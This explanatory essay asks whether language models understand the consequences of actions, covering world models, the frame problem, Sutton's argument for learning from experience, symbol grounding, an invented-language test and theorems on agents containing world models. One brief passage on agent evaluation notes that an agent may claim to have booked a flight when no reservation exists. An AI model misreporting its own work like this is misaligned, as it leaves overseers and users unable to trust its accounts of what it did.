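# Do Language Models Understand the Consequences of Actions in Novel Situations?

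## What it means to understand the consequences of an action

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People ask them what to do and increasingly have them act too, for example by booking flights, editing files or running experiments. Researchers disagree about whether these models understand what actions lead to, especially in situations unlike those in their training data. They disagree partly because "understand" can mean several things.

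Someone asks for the bottom book in a stack of four that has a full cup of coffee on top. They don't mention the cup, but a helper who simply pulls the book out will probably spill the coffee.

Saying that the helper understands this situation could mean that, when asked what will happen, the helper can predict that the cup will fall. It could also mean that the helper acts on this prediction and puts the cup on the table first, even though nobody mentioned it. Or it could mean that the helper cares whether the cup breaks.

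A model may predict the consequences of an action without using that prediction when it acts. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap" in which models have, for instance, correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to write one. Even a model that does act carefully may not care about the outcome. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a point by Haas and colleagues that a model's good answers about moral situations do not prove underlying concern. But a system may not need such concern to use its predictions. A chess program predicts replies and picks its moves accordingly, and few people think it minds losing. At least in a closed world like chess, then, researchers can test whether a model predicts consequences and uses those predictions without settling whether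 it minds anything.

### From predicting text to taking actions

Developers make a language model in stages. In pretraining, the network reads an enormous quantity of text that others wrote and tries to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the network's parameters, written Θ, to make this sum as large as possible:

Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁ ; Θ)

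Here uᵢ is the actual next token, which the model predicts from the k tokens before it. After every guess, the model receives the actual token as its next input, so its guesses don't affect the text that follows. If the model expected the cup to stay put but the cup fell in the story, it continues from the fall, just as it would have after a correct guess. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, bases his case against language models largely on this difference between predicting what people write and finding out what happens.

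The text that language models train on describes many actions and their results. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports that the training data for Claude Opus 5, which the company released in July 2026, contains more than ten trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. The sources include web pages, software code, printed texts and material generated by other AI models.

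Later stages turn the predictor into an assistant. Developers first fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good responses. Reinforcement learning then scores the answers or actions the model produces and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from a second model that imitates human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from a mechanical check, such as whether the code compiles or the solution is correct. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a common method that samples several answers to the same problem and compares their scores. Because the model's own output now affects what it learns next, "never meets the results" describes pretraining better than it describes the finished product. But a failed compilation is a much narrower kind of result than coffee on a carpet.

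A language model on its own only emits text, whereas an agent takes actions, observes their effects and adapts. To turn a language model into an agent, engineers wrap it in a harness. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* describes the harness as the software that calls the model in a loop, carries out the tool calls it writes and determines when to stop. If the model writes a command to delete a file, the harness executes the command and adds the response to the text that the model reads next. The model therefore receives the consequence mostly as more text, and its parameters change only if a developer later trains it on the record.

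Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes two practical points. An agent's score measures the model and harness together, so a poor harness can make a good model look bad. An agent's report can also differ from the actual result of its actions. For example, an agent may end a conversation by saying it has booked a flight, but the test of consequences is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

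### World models

The usual formal name for knowledge of consequences is a world model. In its basic form it is a mapping from a situation and an action to what comes next:

P(next state | state, action)

In the stack-of-books example, the state includes four books with a full cup on top, and the action is pulling out the lowest book. The mapping assigns most of the probability to a spill and a little to the cup staying upright. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) adds a term for the environment, since the same pull has different results in a living room and in orbit. An agent also rarely observes the whole state and has to infer the rest from its history.

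A policy maps an agent's history and goal to an action, whereas a world model predicts what would happen. A system can have a workable policy with hardly any world model. For example, a robot that always clears stacks from the top down would save the cup without predicting anything about cups.

Language models blur the distinction between predicting actions and predicting consequences. Zhu points out that plain next-token prediction trains both at once if an agent's history is written as a goal followed by alternating observations and actions. The model then has to predict an action after each observation and a consequence after each action. Ordinary stories provide similar training whenever they describe what happens after an action such as "she pulled out the bottom book".

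But Zhu also warns that standard pretraining does not guarantee reliable predictions for unfamiliar interventions or over long chains of steps. Accuracy can also be misleading. A world model that got the books, the table and the light through the window right but the cup wrong would score well on most measures of prediction, yet it would be useless for deciding whether to pull.

Researchers also disagree about how much a system needs before the term applies. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish a weak sense from a strong one. In the weak sense, an observer can read the state of the world from the model's internal activity. The strong sense also requires that this representation be consistent, that the model use it, and that it carry over to new situations. Only a representation that meets the strong definition would help much with an unfamiliar stack.

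### What an action leaves alone, and what it needs

Early researchers in artificial intelligence tried to write such mappings by hand in logic, and found that people leave many assumptions unstated. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes considered a person who looks up a friend's number in the telephone book and dials it. They wrote result(p, a, s) for the situation that results when person p performs action a in situation s. Their premises included that the caller has a phone book and a telephone, that the book lists the number, and that the friend is at home. They could not prove from these premises that a conversation follows, because nothing in them established that the caller still had a telephone after looking up the number, or that the friend was still at home.

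The frame problem is how to represent all the facts that an action leaves unchanged. With n actions and m changeable facts, a programmer might need n × m separate statements. Even a small world with 100 actions and 1,000 facts could require 100,000 statements, nearly all of them to record that a particular action does not affect a particular fact.

McCarthy and Hayes suggested listing what each action changes and presuming that everything else stays the same. Pulling out the bottom book directly moves only that book, but the cup on top of the stack moves too. A list of direct effects would omit the cup, so this method would wrongly imply that the cup stays in place. Researchers later called the problem of accounting for such indirect effects the ramification problem.

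Actions also depend on conditions that nobody states. The phone call fails if someone has torn out the page with the number, if the caller is blind, if the telephone system is down, or if the friend has suddenly fallen ill. McCarthy and Hayes listed several such obstacles and said they could keep adding more. McCarthy later called this the qualification problem and gave the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and fit each other, and a reader can always add another condition. The 1969 proposal was to include the word "normally" in the rule, so that dialling normally leads to a conversation unless there is information to the contrary.

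A language model has to learn these default rules from text, but writers usually leave out what every reader takes for granted. Few mention that the telephone is still on the table, for example. The answer to a widely shared question about whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash depends on an unstated fact of this kind, that the car has to get there too. A model also has to learn when a default doesn't hold, which is harder to learn from documents in which it nearly always does.

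### Degrees of novelty

If a case was in the model's training data, the model can predict the consequences from memory. A test of understanding therefore needs a new case, and what is new about it matters a good deal.

The mildest change is new wording, which leaves the facts and the right answer as they were. For example, a mug of tea balances on a pile of novels, and someone wants the one underneath. The probability of the words alone can affect a model's performance. Van Duijn and colleagues cite an experiment by McCoy and colleagues in which GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the solution was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding rule was the same. Models that reason step by step before answering do much better, but they still show the effect.

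A changed condition in a familiar setting is more demanding, because the familiar answer may now be wrong. If the cup is empty and glued to the top book, it no longer makes sense to lift it off first. In a classic psychology story, someone moves a boy's chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while he is out of the room, and the usual answer is that he will look in the blue one. If the cupboards have transparent doors, he can see that the chocolate is in the green one. A model that has only learned the usual ending will still predict that he looks in the blue cupboard.

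A tester can also keep the structure of a familiar problem but replace the names with made-up words. For example, a full dorp rests on four wugs, and whatever rests on a wug drops when someone tugs the wug. Because the model doesn't associate "dorp" with spilled coffee, it has to work from the stated relations.

The last degree is a world whose rules nobody has stated. The agent must try things and watch what happens, as a player does in a game without a manual. In Zhu's terms, the environment is hidden, and the agent can infer it only from the history of actions and observations. A written question can at most include a record of someone else's trials, so it cannot test whether the model would have thought of trying them.

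These degrees do not form a strict order of difficulty. A renamed puzzle with three objects may be easier than a familiar household scene with one odd detail. A result at one degree is also weak evidence about the others, so when one researcher reports that models "generalize" and another reports that they do not, the two may have tested different degrees.

### Why one answer settles little

Suppose a model is asked for the bottom book in a stack and replies that the cup on top should come off first. It may have seen the puzzle in its training data. The presence of test questions or close variants in training data is called contamination, and outsiders can rarely rule it out. Anthropic's summary of its training data names a few large public sources, such as the web archive Common Crawl, but describes the private datasets only as covering diverse domains. It also lists conversations from users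 who send feedback or allow the company to use their data. A question that a tester posts online may therefore end up in the next model's training data. Keeping some questions private and replacing them regularly both help, but a model may still rely partly on memory to answer a new question that resembles a well-known one.

According to *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a single accuracy figure combines language understanding, memorization, shortcuts and actual reasoning. In its tests on a family of ordering problems, strong models did reasonably well within a limited range of complexity but were not competent across the whole family. A newer model can therefore score higher by handling a wider range of complexity, without having learned the general method.

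A model that gives the wrong answer may still understand the consequences of an action. Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does on a given test. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) illustrate the distinction with one student who passes by cheating, without knowing the material, and another who knows it but fails because of nerves. They complain that researchers seldom worry about the second kind of case, though they worry constantly about the first.

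Models, like nervous people, can fail at a task for reasons other than lack of ability. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) discusses the difficulty models have counting the letters in "strawberry". The model may receive that word as three chunks rather than as letters, so the error may reflect how it receives the word rather than poor reasoning. Too little computation can also hide an ability. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can run its internal processing for more or fewer rounds before it answers. In the test sentence, someone puts glow sticks in jars to make lamps and has to buy larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few rounds the model favoured "jars" for the blank, but with more rounds it switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks".

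The distinction is easy to abuse, since a defender of the models can blame any failure on a side issue. It is also hard to draw, as a dispute over letter puzzles shows. Language models did well on puzzles of the form "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but did worse when Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which the models did badly without a tool. Millière and Rathkopf propose that an obstacle is a side issue if it lowers the score and is conceptually independent of the ability under test. By that standard, misreading a letter would excuse a wrong answer about the books, but overlooking the cup would not, because noticing what the request leaves out is a large part of the ability being tested.

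A system can be competent in this sense without working the way humans do. A general procedure for addition would count, even if it were a strange one. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a giant table of memorized sums would not, because it fails on any sum it doesn't contain.

Finally, the same model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so a screenshot of a single success or failure shows only one of the answers it might give. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts, which has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts is about 98%. The higher figure may be the relevant one for a programmer who can discard bad drafts, but someone who keeps a full cup on the books needs the lower one, because every attempt has to succeed.

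## The argument that text cannot replace experience

Richard Sutton won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on reinforcement learning, and he thinks language models are a dead end. He made his case in September 2025 in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Richard Sutton*. He was speaking off the cuff, but his argument comes to roughly this:

1. To understand a world is to predict what will happen in it, including what will follow from one's own actions, and to use those predictions to reach goals.
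2. A language model learns from examples of what people said or did in a situation. It therefore learns to predict what a person would say, which isn't the same as what will happen.
3. A language model has no goal in the world. Its task is to predict tokens, and predicting them doesn't influence which ones arrive.
4. An action is right or wrong only by comparison with a goal, and a prediction only by comparison with what then happens. A language model in use has no goal and predicts no outcome, so nothing that happens can surprise or correct it.
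5. The world is too big for anyone to teach in advance, so whoever acts in it has to keep learning from what happens.

Sutton concludes that language models don't understand the world and that the field should build systems that learn from experience from the start. In the example of the cup on the books, he denies that the model predicts the spill or has any goal that the prediction could serve. His argument has little to do with whether the model cares about the cup. By "goal" he means a reward, which he says can be anything, such as winning at chess or, for a squirrel, getting nuts.

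### Predicting people and predicting outcomes

Patel objected that a language model would need a world model to imitate trillions of tokens of text. Sutton answered that the people who wrote the text have world models, and that the language model only mimics those people.

The two kinds of prediction overlap more than this answer suggests. If writers mostly report accurately what full cups do, a model that predicts their writing well also has to predict the spill. Accident reports, recipes with comments underneath and programmers' complaints about bugs all record the results of people's actions. A model can predict the common cases from remembered phrases. For rarer cases, the best way to predict the text may be to model whatever produced it, though only experiments can show whether networks do that.

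What text teaches differs from what experience teaches where writers have left something out or were wrong. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, imagine an agent that learned to reason from the human experts of an earlier age. Five thousand years ago it might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, a thousand years ago in terms of God, and three hundred years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved past each of these explanations by running experiments and seeing the results. Silver and Sutton write that an agent that can't test its ideas against the world becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

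The argument that text cannot replace experience is strong for things that nobody knows yet, but much weaker for cups and books, because people know what happens to those and have often written it down.

People also learn many consequences second-hand. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of Arctic seal hunting, in which each generation copies its elders because nobody could work out all the steps alone, including how to process the food so that it isn't poisonous. Sutton accepted the account but called such imitation a small thing on top of the trial-and-error learning that humans share with other animals. Even so, a young hunter can know that badly prepared food is dangerous, and avoid it, without ever having been ill, though somebody once had to discover the danger.

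### Goals, surprise and correction

In the interview, Patel challenged Sutton's claim that nothing surprises a model. He said that a model will predict a user's next reply if someone asks it to. Sutton agreed that it would answer well, but said the answer wasn't a prediction in any substantive sense, because the model won't change if the user says something else. Patel then mentioned models that identify an error in their approach to a mathematics problem and start again. Sutton repeated that models make no changes based on what happens.

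They seem to have had different kinds of change in mind. An agent that reads an error message can try something else immediately, but its parameters stay the same, so the next session starts without the lesson unless the harness has saved a note. In the interview, Sutton wanted the lesson to go into the parameters. Earlier that year, Silver and Sutton had used a broader definition. A footnote in their essay says that learning by trial and error may happen "by any means", and one of its two examples is adapting in context to feedback from the environment. By that definition, an agent that changes course after an error has learned from experience. But the lesson still doesn't last, which is a serious objection for anybody who wants an AI colleague.

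The premise about goals has a similar weakness. Patel pointed out that a model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it surely had the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because working out what follows from assumptions is computation, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. But he allowed that the model in some way had the goal of finding the proof. So "no goal" fairly describes pretraining, but not a model that developers have then trained for results.

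Sutton argued against starting with a language model and adding experience. He said that starting with human knowledge had always turned out badly in practice, and speculated that this was because researchers became attached to it and lost to methods that could use more computation. This is a forecast about research strategy, and it could be right even if today's models understand a good deal.

Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, finds a solution to the problems in the training data, but Sutton also argued that nothing in it favours solutions that work in novel situations. He added that if a class of problems has only one workable solution, finding it doesn't count as generalizing. Patel offered the example of coding agents, which can meet a specification in many ways and increasingly pick designs that programmers like. Sutton credited researchers who tinker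 until something generalizes. But if their tinkering succeeds, the resulting model does generalize.

### What experience would add

Silver and Sutton's essay is more conciliatory than the interview and gives more detail about what should replace imitation. They want agents that live in one long stream of events instead of short conversations, and act on their surroundings directly as well as through dialogue. These agents would get their rewards from what happens in their surroundings and would plan in terms of their own experience.

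The part of the argument about rewards matters most here. In a common form of training, a person reads the model's proposed cake recipe and judges whether it is good. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement, because nobody has baked the cake. A grounded reward would come from someone who had eaten it. In the example of the books, a rater who overlooks the cup will approve an answer that spills the coffee, and the model will learn to give more answers like it. Feedback from the actual spill would have corrected both the rater and the model.

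They also describe a way for an agent to learn consequences explicitly. A health assistant might predict how a user's heart rate and sleep would change if it recommended a gym, then compare its prediction with readings from the user's watch and correct its world model.

Silver and Sutton grant that some systems were already learning from experience. AlphaProof, a mathematics program, started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proof system. Coding models increasingly learned by running their code and observing the result. Silver and Sutton also acknowledge that experience alone had not been enough. Programs had mastered Go, poker and StarCraft in simulators with exact rewards, but those methods did not carry over to open-ended problems in the real world, and language models got their breadth from human text. The essay is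 therefore better evidence for adding experience to text than for doing without text, although Silver and Sutton expect experience to "dwarf" human data in the end.

### Whether a model's words are about anything

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued that a person who knows no Chinese can't learn the language from a Chinese dictionary, because each definition leads only to more Chinese. He called this the symbol grounding problem. As *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) explains it, symbols can mean something to the system itself only if some of them get their meaning from a relation to the outside world. Otherwise they are like the words in a printed book, which have meaning only for its readers.

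*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) summarizes Harnad's remedy, in which sensory representations let a system tell things apart and identify them, and so give meaning to a basic set of symbols. The system then combines these symbols to produce the rest. Someone who can recognize a cup, a book and a spill could then understand a sentence about a spill they never saw.

Harnad's symbol grounding problem is about how words get their meaning, which is a more basic question than whether a system predicts, acts or cares. A program might print "the cup will fall" exactly when cups are about to fall, and one could still ask whether its words were about cups. So the problem doesn't imply that a language model will make any particular mistake.

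*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) applies Harnad's question to the lists of numbers that language models compute with. It argues that an inner state is about something in the world if it meets two conditions. The state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carries that information. The second condition makes error possible, because a state selected to track cups can misrepresent a cup, while smoke was not selected to indicate fire and so cannot misrepresent it.

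In a 2026 blog post about the published version, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that language models can meet both conditions. People who live in the world wrote the text, so it "bears the world's imprint". The models' link to the world is indirect, as is most people's link to quarks and ancient cities. They argue that fine-tuning provides the selection, because developers train chatbots to give accurate answers, and inner states that track the facts survive that training because they help. Coelho Mollo and Millière are less sure that pretraining alone can select for such states, and think it most plausible in formal domains such as board games.

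Coelho Mollo and Millière challenge the common intuition that a body would settle the matter. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. Its data would be as rich as any human's, yet it would be learning from other people's dealings with the world, just as a language model does. They conclude that sensory data are neither sufficient nor necessary for a connection to the world. But they also say that the recordings would contain far more information than text about how human actions change things. They treat this as a difference of degree, but it may be the difference that matters for predicting what happens to a cup.

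Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, accepts Coelho Mollo and Millière's view of which kind of grounding matters but argues that the problem remains unsolved. A reader who commented on the blog post objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature but understands nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière can agree that it understands nothing, since they state that a system may have inner states about the world without having a mind or understanding language.

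### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, turned the grounding problem into an argument about language models in particular. They define meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, the things that people use expressions to get across. To understand an expression e is to recover the intent i behind it. A system trained only to predict strings sees members of E but never a pair (e, i), so they argue that it cannot learn the relation, however many strings it sees.

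In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by undersea telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it becomes good at predicting B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building it, and asks how it went. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it repeats something B often said, "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't give useful advice. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, generated "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

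Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't connect words to the things they refer to, and also that it can't foresee what the catapult will do or give advice that works. Unlike Harnad, they predict a difference in behaviour: a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test.

Current chatbots handle the bear question sensibly, so that example no longer supports the argument, but the general claim is harder to refute. Bender and Koller defined a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, and said that their argument did not apply to systems with certain other kinds of training. Chatbots have had a great deal of other training. Advice about bears is also easy to find online. A newly invented catapult would be a better test, because no text describes what it does.

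Colleagues had pointed out to Bender and Koller that public program code includes unit tests, which state what output a piece of code should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller conceded that a learner could in principle pick up the meaning of the code from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognize and interpret them. Ordinary prose provides a looser kind of unit test when it describes an action and then the result. If a large network can learn to use such pairs without being specially equipped to do so, then text alone contains some of what the octopus lacked, though how much remains an open question.

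### Thinking without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding*, David Chalmers (2024) argues against a broader version of these arguments. He formulates it as the claim that language models lack genuine thought because genuine thought requires senses, which they lack. He mainly disputes the premise that thought requires senses.

Chalmers asks the reader to imagine a being that has never sensed anything but judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many primes. Such a being seems conceivable. Chalmers takes it to be possible unless somebody finds a hidden feature of thinking that depends on sensing, and he finds none of the candidates convincing. He then imagines giving the being language. It could come to think about Barack Obama from sentences about him, much as newspaper readers think about people they have never met.

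Chalmers thinks such a being couldn't fully grasp redness or loudness, or know how to ride a bicycle, and that its idea of walking would be incomplete. But he sees no reason it couldn't have the concepts of cause, law and chance. It could therefore know that a load falls when its support is removed, and that coffee stains carpets, without knowing what wet carpet feels like. It might still be unable to judge how hard one can tug a particular book before the cup tips.

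The argument shows at most that a thinker without senses is possible. Chalmers says he isn't arguing that language models are such thinkers, and training on text might fail to produce one for some other reason. He mentions that OpenAI tested GPT-4 on law school exams and similar tests with and without the ability to process images, and that the scores were usually the same or close. But people prepare for those exams largely by reading, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a model understands physical objects such as cups.

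### A test with invented languages

In 2021 Bender and other critics called language models "stochastic parrots", and the phrase became shorthand for the view that the models only recombine patterns of words. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested a strong form of this view, in which surface statistics, such as which words tend to appear together, explain everything the models write.

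They described odd languages in plain English and gave no examples, so following the instructions meant writing text quite unlike the training data. They ran each task 50 times on GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model without assistant training, and Qwen with and without step-by-step reasoning, counting the two Qwen settings as separate models. None of these is among the strongest models of 2026.

One set of tasks tested whether models produced strange output simply because the prompt was strange. Each prompt listed letter pairs that are rare in English. In one version, the model had to ignore the pairs and write an ordinary story. In the other, it had to build a new language from them and write the story in that language. Rare pairs made up a median of 0.2% of GPT-4o's letter pairs in the first version and 57% in the second. OLMo and the reasoning version of Qwen also showed large differences. Llama's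 two sets of stories did not differ reliably.

In another set, the models had to follow every verb with a second, irrelevant one ending in "-qw". When the instructions also required the second verb to be unrelated in meaning to the first, all the models chose less similar verbs, even though verbs that appear close together in English are usually related.

The hardest tasks were translations between two invented systems. In one task the ending "-qw" marked the past tense in the first system and the future in the second, and the other endings shifted in the same way, so copying an ending gave the wrong tense. There were about fifteen such constraints. All the models came closer to the correct answer than random strings did, and Qwen with reasoning sometimes matched it exactly. A version that used numbers and punctuation, in which the prompt and answer shared no characters, was much harder.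 On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen with reasoning had a median similarity of 0.65, GPT-4o 0.06, and OLMo and Llama zero.

Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large training collections for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. They found only one, in unrelated contexts, so the models are unlikely to have memorized the answers. The results are strong evidence against the idea that surface statistics explain everything these models write. They are weaker evidence against Bender and Koller's claim, which was about systems trained only on text prediction. Llama was the closest to such a system, and its results were the weakest. The study also has little bearing on Sutton's claim, because the prompt states every rule and adding "-qw" to a verb has no effect in the world.

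Zimmerman and colleagues themselves think a gap remains, and write that people learn about actions and consequences largely through experience outside language. They make this point in their discussion; their experiments tested no physical consequences. They add that the same consequence can matter very differently to a model and to the people affected. In their example, an agent cancels someone's recent payments, including the rent. This is an operation on symbols for the model, but the tenant may be evicted.

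### Having nothing at stake

The philosopher John Haugeland considered that last point central. He held that computers lack understanding because nothing matters to them. Of the things that "understanding the cup" could mean, he denied that computers have the caring, and he thought that the others did not amount to understanding without it.

The obvious objection to Haugeland is that a chess program plans well without caring whether it loses. Reinforcement learning also gives a system something to gain or lose in a functional sense, which is its score. A follower of Haugeland can answer that the score matters to the developers and the system merely responds to it, and no test of behaviour will settle that disagreement.

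One version of the argument has practical implications. The rules of chess define everything that counts as a loss, but no rules do this for a living room. People notice a cup that might spill partly because they would have to clean the carpet. If caring directs attention to side effects that nobody has mentioned, a system that doesn't care should overlook them more often, even when it could describe them correctly if asked. Developers might still be able to train such a system to check for side effects.

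### What each side should expect

If Sutton is right, models should do well where people have already written down the answer, or where a computer can check it, as in mathematics. They should do badly when a new condition changes the outcome and no text covers the case. They also shouldn't make lasting improvements at a job by doing it. Forecasts of unpublished experiments are a hard test for his view, because nobody has yet reported the result. Matching human experts wouldn't quite refute him, since a model might be imitating the way experts guess, but reliably beating them would be difficult to explain as imitation.

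People who think text contains enough information to learn the consequences of actions should expect models to handle changed conditions and unfamiliar names better as their predictions improve, even without new experience of the world. Their view would be hard to defend if some kind of mistake persisted in larger models trained on more text but disappeared after a little experience.

Both sides expect training on real outcomes to help, so improvement alone doesn't favour either. How well the improvement carries over to other settings is more informative. If a model practises on a few hundred household problems, sees the results, and then stops making similar mistakes in a laboratory or an office, it probably already had most of the relevant knowledge from text and needed to learn when to use it. If it has to learn separately from its mistakes in the laboratory and in the office, Sutton's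 account fits better.

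## What successful action proves about an agent's knowledge

Sutton infers what language models can know from how they learn. One can also infer what a system must know from what it achieves, however it was trained. If a robot keeps getting books out from under full cups, in many rooms and for many purposes, it is hard to believe that the robot has no information about what makes cups fall.

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem with the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. Their proof established much less, since a regulator that does the same thing in every situation can satisfy the theorem. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved something closer to the slogan. Roughly, if an agent performs nearly optimally on a wide enough range of multi-step goals, then anyone who can see what it would do for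 each goal can work out how its environment behaves.

### States, goals and failure rates

The theorem applies to an idealized world with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The world model is again the set of transition probabilities, P(next state | state, action). These probabilities never change, and the agent always sees the exact state.

Every state must also be reachable from every other state eventually. This allows a spilled cup that someone can refill, but rules out a cup that breaks for good. The restriction matters because people often worry most about consequences they can't undo.

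The simplest goal is to reach some state, or to take some action in it, either now, at the next step or eventually. The depth n of a sequence of such goals is the number of goals in it. A composite goal can be met by completing any one of several sequences, and its depth is that of the longest. For example, Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

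The failure rate d measures how far the agent may fall short of the best possible policy. If the best policy would achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with d = 0.1 must achieve it at least 54% of the time. The theorem assumes the agent meets this standard for every composite goal up to depth n and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. It assumes nothing about how the agent learned, so a language model trained only on text would qualify if it performed well enough.

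### How choices reveal probabilities

In the proof, the agent faces a series of bets on a single transition. Suppose that pulling the bottom book spills the coffee with probability 0.3, and that the agent can restore the stack after each pull. It succeeds if it raises its left hand and then gets at most k spills in 25 pulls, or if it raises its right hand and then gets more than k. The agent can't influence how often the coffee spills, so it can only choose the more likely outcome at the start, and the hand it raises shows its choice.

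An observer now increases k from zero. At k = 6, "more than six spills" is the better bet, with a 66% chance of success. At k = 7, "seven spills or fewer" is slightly better, with a 51% chance. The best possible agent therefore switches hands at 7, and 7/25 gives an estimate of 0.28 for the true probability of 0.3. An agent with d = 0.1 can still make the worse bet at k = 7, since 49% is more than nine-tenths of 51%. At k = 8 the chances are 68% and 32%, so it has to switch by then, and the estimate can be no higher than 8/25, or 0.32. The observer needs to see only the agent's first move in each case, not the spills.

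Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole set of transition probabilities. If P̂ is the estimate of a probability P, the general guarantee is

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) ]

The 25 pulls make a goal of depth 51, with one sub-goal for the raised hand and two for each pull. For n = 51 and d = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 when P = 0.5. Deeper goals tighten the guarantee, even for a poor agent. An agent that keeps to a failure rate of d = 0.9 at depth 2,001 still reveals a probability of 0.5 to within 0.05.

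The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P = 0.01, the bound at depth 51 is about 0.021, twice the probability itself. Twenty-five pulls have a 78% chance of producing no spill, so an agent that believes spills are impossible always raises the same hand as an agent that knows the true probability. The bound falls below 0.01 only when the goals are more than about 221 steps deep. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a limited horizon needn't learn such transitions, but a 1% chance of disaster may be a good reason not to act.

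### Agents that look one step ahead

A second theorem by Richens and colleagues covers agents whose goals all concern the state immediately after their first action. Such an agent only needs to rank its options, so its choices, even if perfect, imply no limits on any transition probability. If the agent lifts the cup off instead of pulling the book, this shows at most that lifting is no worse than pulling. The two actions might both nearly always work or both nearly always fail.

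A chatbot that gives one piece of advice about one stack of books is close to this case. The advice alone is weak evidence that the chatbot knows what will happen to the stack. If it also says how likely a spill is, someone can check that estimate.

### Agents that guess and worlds that hide things

Richens and colleagues tested the recovery procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions, using agents that had learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee gave no information about how accurate the recovered model would be. The procedure still worked fairly well. With its depth setting at 50, the average error was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. The researchers had designed these agents to plan with an explicit world model. The experiment therefore shows that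 the procedure can extract a model from an agent's choices, but it doesn't test whether an agent designed without a model would acquire one.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random. The failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent that decides every either-or bet by coin toss already does at least half as well as possible, and its choices reveal nothing about what it knows. The guarantee is also looser, with an error of up to 0.19 for 25 attempts, d = 0.1 and P = 0.5.

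Cifuentes also showed that the result holds when the agent sees only part of the state, or even when every state looks the same to it. The bets require little skill after the first move, so an agent in a dark room can act at random until it has pulled the book 25 times. It won't know how many cups it spilled or whether it won its bet, but to choose the right bet, it had to know how likely spills were. Cifuentes points out that this works because the goals refer to the true state of the world. If they referred only to what the agent observes, an agent in the dark could perform perfectly without knowing any of the probabilities.

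Successful action can also show that an agent remembers something it can no longer see. Suppose an agent saw someone either fill or empty a travel mug, and now sees only the closed mug. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that an agent whose memory does not distinguish the two histories must do badly on bets that depend on the difference. If one bet wins 90% of the time after the mug is filled, and the opposite bet wins 90% of the time after it is emptied, such an agent wins only half its bets, averaged over the two histories. The theorems require only good average performance over a set of tests, which is more realistic than requiring success at every goal.

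But Nayebi showed that a full set of transition probabilities doesn't, in general, determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. An agent might know exactly how often a quick pull and a slow pull spill the coffee, but not whether a slow pull would have prevented the spill that a quick pull just caused.

### Does a language model meet the conditions?

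The theorem's conclusion holds only if the agent is broadly competent. A model that rescues a full cup but also carefully rescues an empty one that is glued in place may have learned a habit. If it fails completely at even one of the goals, its failure rate is 1 and the original theorem guarantees nothing. Nayebi's version tolerates some failures but still requires good performance across bets designed to reveal the probabilities, which an impressive answer or a high exam score does not measure.

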